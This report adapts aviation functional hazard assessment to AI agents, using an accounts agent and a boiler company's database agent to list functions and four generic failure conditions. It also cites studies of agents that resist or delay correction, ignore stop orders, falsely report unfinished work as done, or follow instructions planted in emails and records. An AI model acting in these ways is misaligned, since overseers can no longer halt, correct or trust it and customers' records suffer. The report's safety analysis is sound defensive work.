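# Functional hazard assessment for AI agents, using generic failure conditions

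## Functional hazard assessment and AI agents: the basic ideas

Functional hazard assessment (FHA) is a systematic examination of a system's functions. It identifies what could go wrong with each function and classifies the results by severity. Aircraft designers perform it near the start of a project. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the method in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, which sets out one acceptable way for manufacturers of large aeroplanes to meet the American rule on aircraft systems. Engineers in other safety-critical industries also use versions of it, according to *Functional Hazard Assessment for the eVTOL Aircraft Supporting Urban Air Mobility* (Wasson, Neogi and colleagues, 2022), which applies FHA to an imaginary electric air taxi.

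An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to complete a task. An agent also has functions to perform, and an analyst can ask the same questions about each as in aviation: what happens if the agent does not perform it, performs it badly, performs it when it should not, or produces a wrong result?

### Slowing down on a runway

The usual teaching example is braking. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* takes it from the aviation standard ARP4761 and begins with six aircraft functions: control thrust, control flight path, determine orientation, determine heading and position, control movement on the ground, and control the cabin environment. Controlling movement on the ground is divided into smaller functions, including "decelerate aircraft on the ground". That function can go wrong in at least three ways.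 The aircraft may lose the ability to slow down, slow down less than it should, or brake when nobody wanted it to.

The analyst also has to consider when the failure happens. An aircraft needs to slow down while taxiing, after landing, and in a rejected take-off, where the crew abandons the take-off run. The Ministry works through only complete loss of deceleration, and even for that one failure the result differs a great deal from row to row.

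| Failure condition | Phase | Effect on aircraft and crew | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of deceleration, no warning | Landing or rejected take-off | Crew cannot slow the aircraft, which overruns at high speed | Catastrophic |
| Loss of deceleration, no warning | Taxi | Aircraft touches a terminal, vehicle or other aircraft at low speed | Major |
| Loss of deceleration, crew warned | Landing | Crew picks a more suitable airport, alerts the ground emergency services and prepares the occupants for an overrun | Hazardous |
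| Loss of deceleration, crew warned | Taxi | Crew steers clear of obstacles | No safety effect |

The Ministry's original labels all four rows "unannunciated", meaning that the crew gets no warning. This is probably a mistake in the last two rows, since a crew can divert to a better airport only if it knows that the brakes have failed. The original also has columns for the function, references, and verification or target probability. The two most severe rows refer to a fault tree, and the other two give a target rate. The severity terms come from a fixed five-level scale.

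These rows differ partly in what the crew knows. Airbus recounts a real landing in which the aircraft touched down normally at a ground speed of 142 knots, the automatic brakes engaged, and a light marked DECEL came on as the aircraft began to slow. When the crew felt the deceleration drop, the pilot monitoring the instruments saw that the DECEL light had gone out, although the light marked ON was still lit. He announced that the automatic braking was lost, and the other pilot applied full manual braking. The DECEL light was useful because it showed whether the aircraft was slowing down, while the ON light showed only that the crew had switched the equipment on.

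The same landing also shows why an analyst separates a function from the machinery that performs it. Spoilers, reverse thrust and wheel brakes all helped slow that aircraft. SAE International's *SAE AIR6110A*, a worked example for an imaginary airliner, distinguishes the function, "Decelerate Aircraft On Ground", from the braking system.

### Function, failure, error and failure condition

The FAA's circular defines 28 terms but not "function", so the dictionary meaning has to serve. *Standard Approach to Identifying and Defining Functions for Systems Development* (2022), a paper published by SAE, points out that the industry standards rely on an understanding of functions yet give no specific guidance on how to define one. In a definition that fits aviation practice, a function is something the system is meant to do, stated without saying which part does it. For example, "decelerate the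 aircraft on the ground" still applies after a change from hydraulic to electric brakes, whereas "apply hydraulic pressure to the wheel brakes" does not. The broadest functions stay the same whether a person or a computer flies the aircraft. Wasson and colleagues start from the three that aviators generally recognise: aviate, navigate and communicate.

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component, part or element no longer functions as intended. A failure mode is a specific way in which this can happen. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak. An error is an omission or wrong action by the crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake by the developers in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. People who work with language models use the word "error" differently and say that a model "made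 an error" when it invents an invoice number. In the FAA's vocabulary, the invented number is a result, and any error was made earlier, for instance in what the developers asked for or how they built the system.

The rows of the table list failure conditions, rather than failures or errors. A failure condition is a state that one or more failures or errors cause or help to cause. The analyst describes it by its effect on people or on the larger system in given circumstances. For an aircraft, those circumstances include the phase of flight, bad weather or other adverse conditions, and outside events.

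Describing the state by its effect has several practical advantages. Dozens of separate faults can leave an aircraft unable to stop, but the overrun is equally bad whichever one caused it, so the analyst can judge the severity once. The analyst can also describe the effect before anyone has designed the brakes. The FAA notes that aeroplane-level failure conditions do not depend on how the functions are implemented, and the UK Ministry of Defence counts it as an advantage that the analysis can start before anyone has chosen between hardware, software and a human operator. Finally, the effect guides the later search for causes. An engineer who knows that silent loss of braking on landing is catastrophic can look for everything that might cause it, including things that a parts list would not suggest.

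Wasson and colleagues tracked causes throughout their work but left them out of the published table for reasons of convention and space. They distinguish events from states. The failure of a function is an event, and the hazard is the state it leaves behind, in which harm is possible but has not yet happened. In one of their examples, an air taxi has a function called "dynamically replan", which works out a new route when weather or traffic gets in the way. The function fails during the approach and leaves the pilot with an underspecified plan, which names a landing site that has more than one pad. The pilot guesses which one to use and lands on the wrong one, damaging the aircraft and some equipment while maintenance workers stand nearby. The accident happens because the pilot acts on a bad plan, with no broken machinery involved, and this is much closer to how an AI agent does damage than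 a burst hydraulic line is.

### Where the assessment comes in the process

ARP4761A, SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft, Systems, and Equipment*, describes the standard process for civil aircraft. SAE, a standards body, published the first version in 1996 and the current one in 2023.

Engineers perform the FHA first, once for the whole aircraft and then for each system, as they decide which systems will perform which functions. In the preliminary safety assessments that follow, they examine the proposed design against the failure conditions identified in the FHA. Once the design is complete, they must show in a system safety assessment that the finished system meets the objectives. Throughout this process, they also carry out common-cause analyses to look for single events or defects that would defeat several functions at once.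 They update the FHA whenever the design changes or they learn something new.

*Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, a NASA group, explains how much later work depends on this early table. Its results supply the safety requirements and the hazards that later analyses examine in detail, and its severity ratings determine how rigorously the developers must check each function. A poor FHA can therefore leave a team with the wrong requirements, and the team may then test and verify the system thoroughly against them and still produce an unsafe system.

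This report often refers to two of the later analyses. In the first, fault tree analysis, engineers start from one failure condition, such as silent loss of braking on landing, and identify the events that would cause it, alone or in combination. They then do the same for each event until they reach basic failures whose likelihood they can estimate. The finished diagram shows which combinations of failures are enough to cause the condition.

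Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The engineer takes a part, lists its failure modes and traces the effect of each one up to the system and the aircraft. The results can then feed the bottom of a fault tree. The FAA acknowledges that nobody can do this exhaustively, part by part, for equipment built from modern microcircuits. Engineers may then analyse a unit's functions instead of its parts, but the results are less certain. To compensate, the FAA suggests pessimistic assumptions, for example that every failure mode leads to the condition under study.

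How thoroughly engineers analyze a failure condition depends on its rating in the first table. For a minor one, an appraisal of the design and its installation is enough. For hazardous and catastrophic ones, the FAA wants a very thorough assessment and early agreement with the regulator on how the applicant will carry it out.

### How an AI agent works

Imagine that a small firm uses an agent for its accounts, and that a manager asks it to pay the printer's overdue invoice.

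The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs around it. The program assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, and descriptions of the available tools, which can search the mailbox, open a file or make a payment. The model takes this text as input and generates more text. The output may include a short plan, and it includes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a mailbox search for the printer's name. The model has no access to the mailbox, so the program performs the search, adds the results to the text and runs the model again.

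Now the input includes three emails. The model generates a call to open the attached invoice. On the next round, the input also includes the amount and the account number, and the model generates a call to pay the invoice. The bank's system returns a confirmation or a refusal, which the program adds to the input as well. The loop continues until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, or until the program reaches a time or cost limit. The manager then reads that the agent has paid the invoice. Unless she checks the bank account herself, this message is her only evidence of the payment. It serves the same purpose as the DECEL light, and the same model that chose the payment also wrote it.

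The agent's functions are reading its input, deciding on steps, calling tools, reading the results and reporting. Its components are a model, instructions, tools with permissions attached, perhaps a memory that lasts between tasks, and perhaps a monitor that checks its actions.

### What changes when the system is an agent

In an AI agent, one learned model performs most of the functions. On an aircraft, different equipment usually handles braking and navigation, so a fault in one need not affect the other. In the accounts agent, a single model interprets the invoice, plans the steps, fills in the payment and writes the report. If it takes the account number from the wrong line, the mistake passes into the payment and then into the report, which confirms the payment as if nothing were wrong. The FAA has a rule for a similar case. Where one system contributes to several functions of the aeroplane,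 analysts should work from the top down and consider common causes as they go.

The model's behaviour came from training rather than being written line by line, so no design document states what the model will do with a given email. After a wrong payment, there may be no broken part to find. The definition of a failure condition covers both failures and development errors, so engineers don't have to settle whether the payment was a failure or the late result of a development error.

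Such an agent is "complex" by the FAA's definitions, because people cannot easily understand how it fails without analytical methods. It is also hardly "conventional", the FAA's term for systems that closely resemble already approved ones in common use. For a complex system, the FAA asks analysts to postulate the effects of possible failures systematically, singly and in combination, rather than rely only on experience with similar products.

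People also set an agent's tasks in open language, which is a harder problem for the method. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on safety requirements for robots, argues that existing automated hazard analysis assumes a finite list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and fundamentally fails once users can ask for anything, because the risk takes shape only when the instruction arrives. This is a strong objection, but it seems to affect the table's phase column more than the others. The list of functions can stay fixed, because the agent still has to take in information, plan, call tools and communicate whatever the manager types. But the consequences of a failure vary with the task. One wrong digit in a tool call may misfile a receipt or send a year's rent to a stranger. For an aircraft, the phase column lists a handful of phases that everyone knows in advance, but an agent has no comparable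 list.

Aviation is facing a similar problem. Mbaye and colleagues observe that the severity of losing an unmanned aircraft depends on whether it is over a city or open country, and that its functions can vary with the mission. They add that autonomy moves work from the operator to the design. A pilot's misjudgment of the weather is traditionally treated as human error and addressed through training, but when the aircraft makes that judgment itself, the safety assessment has to cover the mistake. In the braking table, the less severe outcome, both on landing and in taxi, depends on a crew that knows the brakes have failed and acts on it, whereas many AI agents run with nobody watching.

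SAE International states that ARP4761A contains no information on security threats, and the FAA excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from its definition of external events. But an agent that reads incoming email can receive text from any stranger, including fake payment instructions. An analyst who used the same exclusions as aviation would leave out such attacks, which may be the most likely cause of a serious loss for the accounts agent.

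### Why list what the agent does?

As of October 2026, no published assessment appears to apply the full aviation method to a language-model agent. Most work that combines hazard analysis and language models uses the model to assist the analyst. For example, *SAFARI* (2026) tests several leading models on real hazard analyses from industry, under the automotive functional-safety standard. The closest work is *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies hazard analysis to an AI tool that itself writes hazard analyses. Its findings include a model call that nobody logged and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. However, it uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions in a control structure, including those that occur when nothing has failed. Rows about agents in an FHA table are therefore adaptations without the standing of established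 aviation practice.

Some specialists doubt that the aviation process is good enough for modern aircraft, let alone for agents. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* says the process has limited effectiveness for complex, software-intensive systems, and reworks the standard's wheel-brake example using STPA, a newer technique.

Listing what an agent does is more useful to an analyst than listing its parts. The parts list for the accounts agent is short, and its most important entry is the model. The analyst can write "produces wrong output" beside it, which is true but too vague to show what to guard against. A row that pairs the function "make a payment" with the failure "pays the same invoice twice" lets the analyst identify the loss, see who probably bears it, and test for it by giving the agent an invoice that the firm has already settled. The row also stays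 valid when the developer swaps in a newer model, although the likelihood of a double payment may change greatly.

The UK Ministry of Defence warns, however, that functional analysis is poor at finding hazards that come from particular components or their location, and that engineers must combine it with other techniques. A leaked password for the bank's system is one such hazard, and thinking about how the agent pays invoices won't necessarily reveal it. The Ministry also warns that the analysis is only as good as the description of the functions, and that if the list omits a subsidiary or non-obvious function, the analysis can miss its hazards too. For the accounts agent, "keep the firm's bank details out of outgoing email" is as much a function as "pay invoices", but much easier to forget.

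## Writing down the agent's functions

Aviation gives an analyst little help in writing the list of functions. Mbaye and colleagues looked for gaps in applying FHA to autonomous aircraft and found that ARP4761A mostly prescribes the columns of the table and supplies examples. It contains very little on how to identify the functions or how to handle an assessment that becomes complicated. An older SAE standard, ARP926, does show how to draw a system as a diagram of connected functions. Mbaye and colleagues warn that without a systematic method, the list often varies with the expert who writes it.

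One reason for the variation, according to Hulse, Mbaye and Irshad (2024) in *Defining a Modelling Language to Support Functional Hazard Assessment*, is that analysts mix up abilities that a system must keep throughout its operation, tasks that it completes or fails, and the components that do the work. For example, turning left is a task that an aircraft may perform many times in one flight. It depends on a lasting ability to control the aircraft's attitude, and on components such as the wings and ailerons. Engineers who don't readily think in functions tend to list components instead.

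### A customer database for a boiler company

The company in this example is imaginary, and the procedure is an adaptation of aviation practice.

A company sells and services gas boilers for about 60,000 households. Its customer database holds names, addresses, contact details, service contracts, payment details and a mark against every boiler under a safety recall. The company uses the database for billing, scheduling engineers and sending recall letters. Customers report changes through a web form or by email, so anyone can send a ticket, including non-customers.

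An agent handles about 200 tickets a day, at all hours. It reads each ticket, plans the changes, runs database commands and reports to the support staff, who work on weekdays from 8 am to 6 pm. At 6 pm each day, the scheduling system copies the addresses for the next day's visits. The company backs up the database every night and keeps each backup for 30 days.

A data manager has set the agent's limits. A customer's ticket can authorise changes only to that customer's name, address and contact details. Support staff can authorise other changes to at most 50 records at a time. The data manager must approve larger batches and every merger of two records. The agent must never delete a customer or change payment details. The database rejects commands that touch payment details, but the other limits exist only in the agent's written instructions.

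### From the purpose to the list

The analyst starts by stating the purpose of the deployment in terms of the people who depend on it. Here, the purpose is to keep customer records correct and private, so that invoices, engineers and safety notices reach the right household. This statement would still make sense if a clerk did the job, which is a good sign that it does not describe how the agent works.

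The analyst then lists the outward functions, which are the results that people outside the agent rely on. Each needs a verb and an object, as in "correct a customer record". The analyst can find them by asking what each person named in the purpose would miss if the agent disappeared, and what they would object to if the agent worked carelessly. The second question helps identify expectations that people don't put in a ticket, such as privacy.

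To find the inner functions, the analyst follows one outward function from beginning to end. For example, a customer writes that she has moved. The agent has to establish who she is, what she wants and what her record contains (perceiving). It then has to decide what to change (planning), make the change (tool calling) and tell the staff (communicating). Looking up her record is technically a tool call too, so the analyst counts obtaining information as perceiving and changing something as tool calling.

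An analyst who works only from the written job description will miss what the clerk did without instructions. For example, a clerk might have noticed that a ticket came from an unfamiliar email address and phoned the customer. If the agent takes over the tickets, somebody has to decide whether it should also check for suspicious ones, and the list of functions should reflect that decision.

Finally, the analyst compares the list with the agent's tools and permissions. If a permission serves no listed function, either the list is missing a function or the agent has access it does not need.

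| Function | What calls for it | Acceptable result | By when | Under whose authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outward** | | | | |
| Correct a customer record | A ticket reporting a wrong or changed detail | The right record holds the right detail, and nothing else has changed | 6 pm the same day, for tickets that arrive by 4 pm | The customer, for their own name, address and contact details; otherwise staff |
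| Merge duplicate records | Two records that appear to describe one household | One record holds everything of value from both, including any recall | Five working days | Data manager, case by case |
| Make other changes that staff request | An instruction from support staff | The change that the staff member meant, and no other | As the instruction states | That staff member, up to 50 records; data manager above that |
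| Keep customer data private | Always in force | Nobody receives data they have no right to see | At all times | Data manager; no ticket can waive it |
| **Inner** | | | | |
| Perceive | A new ticket, a reply or a planned change to a record | A true account of who is asking, what they want and what the record holds | Before planning | Data manager, who grants access |
| Plan | A request that the agent has read | Changes that meet the request within the limits, or a question to staff | Before the first command | Whoever authorised the request |
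| Call tools | A plan with any approval it needs | Each planned command takes effect once, on the intended records | Within ten minutes of the plan or approval | Whoever authorised the plan |
| Check its own work | A command that has run | Any difference between the plan and the database comes to light | Before the report to staff | Data manager, by standing instruction |
| Communicate | Work that is finished, refused, unclear or awaiting approval | Staff have a true account of what has changed and what has not | Within 15 minutes | Data manager, by standing instruction |
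| Stop when told | A stop message | No new command starts, and staff learn what remains half done | Ten seconds | Any member of support staff |

### What to record about each function

The analyst compares the agent's behaviour with the four columns after the name, and needs them to tell whether a function was missing, badly timed, uncalled for or wrong in content. The next step applies these four failure conditions to every row.

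The column recording what calls for each function matters because agents can start the wrong job. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) classified 125 confirmed failures involving skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. In two cases, the skill's name, description or guidance on when to use it led the agent to apply it to a task it didn't fit, while 86 cases were faults in implementing the task. Since the first kind of failure was rare in that sample, an analyst with limited time should probably spend more of it describing an acceptable result than filling in this column.

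That description has to let someone who did not watch the agent work decide whether the result is good enough. "The record is updated" is too weak, because it would still be true if the agent also overwrote a neighbour's address. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes tests that plant hazards in the material an agent reads. On every run, the graders look for irreversible effects outside the task, for claims that unfinished work succeeded or that the agent took actions it never took, and for runs that end without any report to the user. These checks correspond, in order, to the table's phrases "nothing else has changed", "a true account" and "staff have".

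Each deadline needs a reason. For example, if the system copies an engineer's schedule at 6 pm, a correction at 7 pm is too late to help the engineer, even though the record will look correct the next morning. Hulse and colleagues let analysts tag a function with its start, its end and the interval at which it changes. These tags distinguish functions that have a definite end, such as correcting a record, from those that don't, such as protecting privacy.

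The authority column is added for agents because an agent receives both the manager's instructions and a stranger's email as text, whereas a pilot's commands and a passenger's remarks reach an aircraft by different routes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* tests this with one of its planted hazards, in which the user states a requirement and someone else contradicts it in a record that the agent reads. The agent fails if it obeys the other person. For the boiler company, a customer's ticket that says "and change the address for everyone in my building" is a request for the staff to consider, since the customer has authority over only one record.

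The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Hulse and colleagues describe, gives each function six characteristics: inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, time and control. The table covers four of them fairly well but omits preconditions and resources. Merging records is hard to undo, so it would be worth adding a column for preconditions such as "last night's backup succeeded".

### How finely to divide the work

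NASA's *Intro to Hazard Analysis with the Functional Reasoning Design Language (FRDL)*, a tutorial, leaves the analyst to decide how to represent the system, what to assume about how effects spread and when to stop. A practical rule for stopping is to split a function when its parts can fail separately, with different effects on people. "Handle tickets" is too coarse by this rule, because the only failure to write beside it is "handles tickets badly". "Choose the right column name" is too fine, because it describes a step in writing one kind of database command, and the row would become useless if the company changed its software.

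Splitting functions also adds work. The table has ten functions, so the four failure conditions give 40 rows before the analyst considers any difference in circumstances. Thirty functions would give 120. Correcting a phone number and correcting an address could be separate functions, but it takes less work to keep one function and record the detail being corrected as a circumstance.

Neither a tree nor a list shows how one function affects another. Hulse and colleagues criticise the usual tree of functions and sub-functions for this. The analyst should therefore note beside each inner function which other functions use its result. For instance, planning uses the account that perceiving produces, and checking uses both the plan and the database.

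The same component will also contribute to the functions in many rows. In a car, for example, all four wheels contribute to accelerating, supporting the frame and controlling the path of travel. In the boiler company's agent, one language model contributes to all six inner functions. The National Academies' *Decomposition of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* accepts this kind of repetition because it helps to identify how important and widely used a technology is.

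### Memory, checking and stopping

Whether memory needs its own row depends on what people expect of it. The support staff care that a merger awaiting approval on Friday goes ahead on Monday, not whether the agent has a store of notes, which is only a component. The table therefore treats reading old notes as part of perceiving. The notes carry no authority of their own, which matters because a false statement copied from one ticket could mislead the agent weeks later. If the company also promised to remind customers about their annual service, that reminder would be an outward function, and losing the notes would be one way for it to fail.

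Checking needs its own row in the table of functions because its failure stays hidden as long as everything else works. If the analyst made checking part of tool calling, an agent that never checked anything would look the same as one that checked every change, until the first bad command. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, lists failure to validate tool outputs as one of several behavioural failure modes. That is adequate for labelling an incident afterwards, but in a table of functions it would hide a safeguard that the company relies on. A separate row also lets the company later assign checking to an ordinary program that compares the database before and after each change.

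Stopping needs a row for a similar reason, and because the order to stop comes from outside at an unpredictable moment. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates test scenarios for agents and evaluates the results, distinguishes failing to respond to interruption from resisting or delaying correction. It found four cases of the first and eleven of the second, too few to estimate a rate. Weak reasoning about authority was the main problem in all four interruption failures and in five of the eleven correction cases. If this pattern holds more widely, an agent may fail to stop because it misjudges whose instruction counts, so the row for stopping has to name the people who can give the order.

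### Other ways of dividing an agent

Most published schemes for dividing up an agent were designed for studying attacks or classifying incidents, and they don't transfer directly to a hazard table. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026), a survey of agent security, divides an agent into four "functional components": perception, brain, memory and action. This list mixes functions (perception and action) with components (the brain and memory). The survey places reasoning and planning under the brain, and permission checks under action. It has no separate category for communicating with the user, although a false report can do as much damage at the boiler company as a false command.

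Zhang and colleagues also group earlier work by whether it divides the subject by stage of development, by qualities such as privacy and fairness, by component, or by level of autonomy. They object that studies of components usually treat each one in isolation, although the most dangerous threats often arise from interactions between components, for example when an agent retrieves wrong information and bases its plan on it. A table of functions has the same weakness if the analyst doesn't record which functions depend on the output of others.

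Grouping failures by qualities is the least useful approach for finding functions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) sorts failures into five dimensions of trust, and its safety group contains runaway use of computing resources, failures that spread across connected systems, and tool calls that break access rules. These could come from planning, tool calling or a failure to stop, so the group works better as a checklist of consequences at the end. *AgentDoG* makes a more useful distinction between harm through behaviour and harm through the text itself. But a false report to staff doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the text causes harm only when somebody acts on it.

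STPA also describes a system by what it does, but as a hierarchy of controllers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that controllers send control actions down to a process and receive feedback from it. An STPA diagram of the boiler company would include the data manager, the staff, the agent and the database. It would show the lines of authority more clearly than a table, so it would be worth drawing before filling in the last column.

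The four main inner functions have some independent support from aviation. NASA's modelling language lets an analyst tag behaviour as perception, planning, communications or control. For a database agent, control consists of tool calls.

### More structured models of functions

Mbaye and colleagues at NASA propose a three-step computational version of FHA to reduce the dependence on individual judgment. Software first searches old incident reports and operating data for hazards that an expert might not think of. The analyst then describes the functions and their connections in a formal language. Finally, a simulation runs through many combinations of faults and conditions, and the analyst repeats it whenever the design changes. Where a new kind of aircraft has no history, they suggest using records from piloted aircraft, because pilots and automation perform the same function. The boiler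 company's equivalent records are its old tickets and every correction that a clerk later had to reverse.

The proposal is still mainly a plan. It acknowledges that the early efforts behind it lacked sufficient integration, and that simulations take considerable work to set up and validate and still reflect the analyst's assumptions. The formal language exists, and Hulse and colleagues demonstrate it on a disaster-response drone in a case study they describe as limited in scope. One case study cannot show whether two analysts using the language would produce the same list. A cheaper option for a company without such tools is to ask two people to write the list separately and discuss every difference.

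### When users can ask for anything

The weakest row in the table is "make other changes that staff request". A staff member might type "tidy up the customers we lost last year", and no analyst could have listed that task in advance. *ARGOS* raises this objection about household robots and proposes describing the things in an instruction instead of listing what the robot does.

Suppose someone asks a robot to deliver hot soup while a child is playing. The ARGOS system identifies the child and the delivery and looks up each in a set of expert-written rules. The rule for a child specifies, among other things, a height of 80 to 120 centimetres and a sideways acceleration of more than 2 metres per second squared within 0.3 seconds. The system then prompts a language model to work out how these properties might combine to cause harm. In this case, the child could dart across, causing the robot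 to make an emergency stop that spills the soup and scalds the child. In a second stage, the model uses the robot's specification and a safety standard for personal care robots to turn the hazard into a requirement, which here limits how hard the robot may brake.

The researchers expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared their method, ARGOS, with a plain request to the same model and with a request to reason step by step. Another language model scored the results out of ten. For uncovering rare or hidden hazards, ARGOS scored 8.21, the plain request 6.73 and step-by-step reasoning 6.57. Three human reviewers scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced each one. Their average scores were 7.26 for ARGOS, 6.43 for the plain request and 5.29 for step-by-step reasoning. They found the step-by-step scenarios repetitive. In one set, about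 delivering hot water, the risk of slipping came up six times.

A further comparison covered the safety requirements. A plain request scored 7.38 overall, and adding only the safety standard gave a slightly lower 7.28. Adding only expert-written properties gave 7.85, and adding both gave 7.97. The experts' knowledge of the things involved seems to have helped much more than the text of the standard.

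These results support the use of properties, but they do not show that lists of functions fail. The comparisons covered only ways of prompting a language model, and none included a human analyst working from a function table. The scores also measure the quality of the scenarios each method produced, not how many real hazards it missed. ARGOS also needs a fixed list of the robot's abilities, even though the instructions the robot receives are open-ended. Its prompts specify what the robot can sense and do, and forbid the model to assume any other capability.

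An analyst can answer the objection similarly for the database agent. Staff can type any request, but the agent can affect the records only through database commands, and the company can list who can approve which changes, and to how many records. Under these limits, an agent asked to "tidy up" 3,000 customers lost last year would have to ask the data manager first, whatever "tidy up" means. The analyst can then judge the open row by the worst change the limits allow, without predicting the request.

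This works only if something enforces the limits. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* describes a hazard in which text that the agent reads prompts it to write to an app outside its task. The agent has access to the app and nothing blocks the write, so it usually goes through. At the boiler company, the database enforces only the ban on changing payment details. The 50-record limit depends on the agent following its instructions, so for now the worst case on the open row covers all 60,000 households.

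The wording of the limits matters too. A database's command language is nearly as open-ended as English. A single update command can change one phone number or every phone number in the table, so permission to "run update commands" limits very little. However, the database can enforce a limit on which fields and how many records a command may change.

The agent can still make harmful changes within enforced limits. A staff member might ask it to mark 30 old recall letters as answered, which is well under the limit. The properties that ARGOS relies on would help here. If the company had written down that an open recall may mean a family is living with a dangerous boiler, the analyst would have a reason to treat the recall field differently from a phone number and require the data manager's approval for even one change to it.

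## The four generic failure conditions

After listing the functions, the analyst asks how each could fail. Four generic failure conditions apply to every function: loss of function, malfunction, inadvertent activation and erroneous output. These conditions are useful only if two analysts classify the same event the same way, and everyday language makes this difficult. If the boiler company's agent corrects an address an hour too late, one analyst might write "failed to update the record" and another "updated the record late".

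| Failure condition | Definition | Example: correcting an address |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | Something calls for the function, and the agent does not perform it | The new address never reaches the database |
| Malfunction | Something calls for the function, and the agent performs it late, partly, intermittently, repeatedly or without stopping | The new address reaches the database at 7 pm, after the scheduling system has copied the next day's visits |
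| Inadvertent activation | The agent performs the function when nothing called for it or authorised it | The agent changes an address because a stranger asked |
| Erroneous output | Something calls for the function, and the agent performs it, but the content of the result is wrong | The agent enters house number 17 instead of 71 |

Aviation has only two categories, loss of function and malfunction, and the FAA's definition of a failure includes both. An aviation engineer would therefore call the last three rows malfunctions. Giving "malfunction" a narrower meaning and separating out the other two conditions is an adaptation for AI agents, made mainly because different safeguards work against each condition. A timer can reveal a loss, and a limit inside the database can block an unauthorised change, but only a comparison with the customer's ticket can reveal a wrong house number.

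### A simple model of a function

A small model shows where the four conditions come from. It is also an adaptation and does not belong to any aviation standard.

Let x stand for everything that matters on one occasion when the agent might perform a function, such as the ticket, the records it concerns, any approvals and the time of day. The specification then has to settle three things:

- The trigger, T(x), is true if something calls for the function and the right person has authorised it.
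- The acceptable contents, A(x), are all the results that would be right.
- The limits, W(x), cover how late the result may be, how much of the work the agent should do, how often it should do it and when it should stop.

The boiler company's table of functions already contains most of this. The columns showing what calls for each function and who authorises it give T, the acceptable result gives A, and the deadline gives most of W. Phrases such as "takes effect once" also belong to W.

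The agent performs correctly in only two cases. Either T(x) is false and it produces nothing, or T(x) is true and it produces a result with contents in A(x) and within the limits W(x).

| Trigger T(x) | Any result? | Contents in A(x)? | Within W(x)? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | No | – | – | Correct |
| False | Yes | – | – | Inadvertent activation |
| True | No | – | – | Loss of function |
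| True | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| True | Yes | Yes | No | Malfunction |
| True | Yes | No | Yes | Erroneous output |
| True | Yes | No | No | Erroneous output and malfunction |

Each column has only two answers, so these seven rows are the only possibilities. Every departure from the specification therefore falls under at least one of the four conditions. Two conditions can overlap (last row), for example when an address is both late and wrong. The analyst should then record both, since meeting the deadline would not correct the address.

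In the model, inadvertent activation is a failure whatever the result contains, because nothing called for a result. To judge how bad this condition could be, the analyst has to consider everything the function can do. For tool calling at the boiler company, that means every command the database will accept.

### Rules for borderline events

A late result becomes a loss once it is no longer useful to anyone. An address corrected late, at 7 pm, is a malfunction because it will still be right for next month's invoice. If the agent obeys a stop message only after running every remaining command, the analyst should record a loss, because there was nothing left to stop.

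An early result counts as inadvertent activation because the trigger is not yet true. For example, a customer says she will move on 1 November, and the agent changes her address in October. The same applies if the agent merges two records before the data manager has approved the merge.

Wrong amounts are harder to classify. A workable rule is to judge each piece of the result separately. If every piece would be acceptable by itself, the event is a malfunction, because only the number, timing or duration is wrong. For example, an agent malfunctions when it runs a correct command twice. If any piece would be unacceptable by itself, the event is an erroneous output, as when the agent records a service interval of 21 months instead of 12.

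Analysts also have to agree on which function's row they are filling in, because the same event can be a different failure condition for different functions. Suppose a customer reports that she has moved and the agent changes the address of everyone in her building. For "correct a customer record", this is an erroneous output, because the ticket required a correction but the result includes extra changes. For planning and tool calling, the classification depends on the plan. If the plan covered only the customer's address, the extra commands had no trigger and were inadvertent activations of tool calling. If the plan covered the whole building, tool calling worked as specified and planning produced the erroneous output.

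The model is harder to apply to "keep customer data private", because that function is always in force. The analyst can deal with this by treating each outgoing message as a separate occasion. The trigger is true when the message contains data the recipient has no right to see, and the agent must then withhold that data. Loss of function means the agent sends the data. Inadvertent activation means the agent withholds data from someone entitled to it. An analyst who thinks of privacy only as a ban on disclosure could easily miss this second failure.

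### Gaps and mistakes in the specification

The four conditions are complete only relative to the specification, and the analyst cannot apply them where T, A or W is undefined. For example, A(x) is undefined for a staff member's request to "tidy up the customers we lost last year", so two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether the result is erroneous. If nobody has decided whether the agent should watch for suspicious tickets, an analyst cannot call it a loss of function when the agent ignores one.

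A specification can also be clear but wrong. The U.S. Army's *Reliable Software Statement of Work Language Guidance* (2022), written for weapon and combat systems, gives three origins for software failure modes: a faulty specification or design, a specification that omits a crucial detail or scenario, and code that departs from the specification. According to the guidance, more than half of all software faults have historically come from specifications or design. In one of its examples, NASA's DART spacecraft had a velocity accuracy requirement of ±2 metres per second, which was the wrong number. In another, the engineers of Denver Airport's baggage system assumed that every bag would lie perfectly on the belt, so they wrote no code for bags that did not.

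In the model, a system that meets a mistaken specification counts as correct. If the boiler company's scheduling system began copying addresses at 5 pm instead of 6 pm, the agent could meet its deadline every day while engineers went to old addresses. The UK Ministry of Defence covers this possibility by asking what hazards might come from the normal operation of each function. An analyst can likewise ask, for every row, who could be harmed if the agent did exactly what the specification requires.

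### Other generic lists

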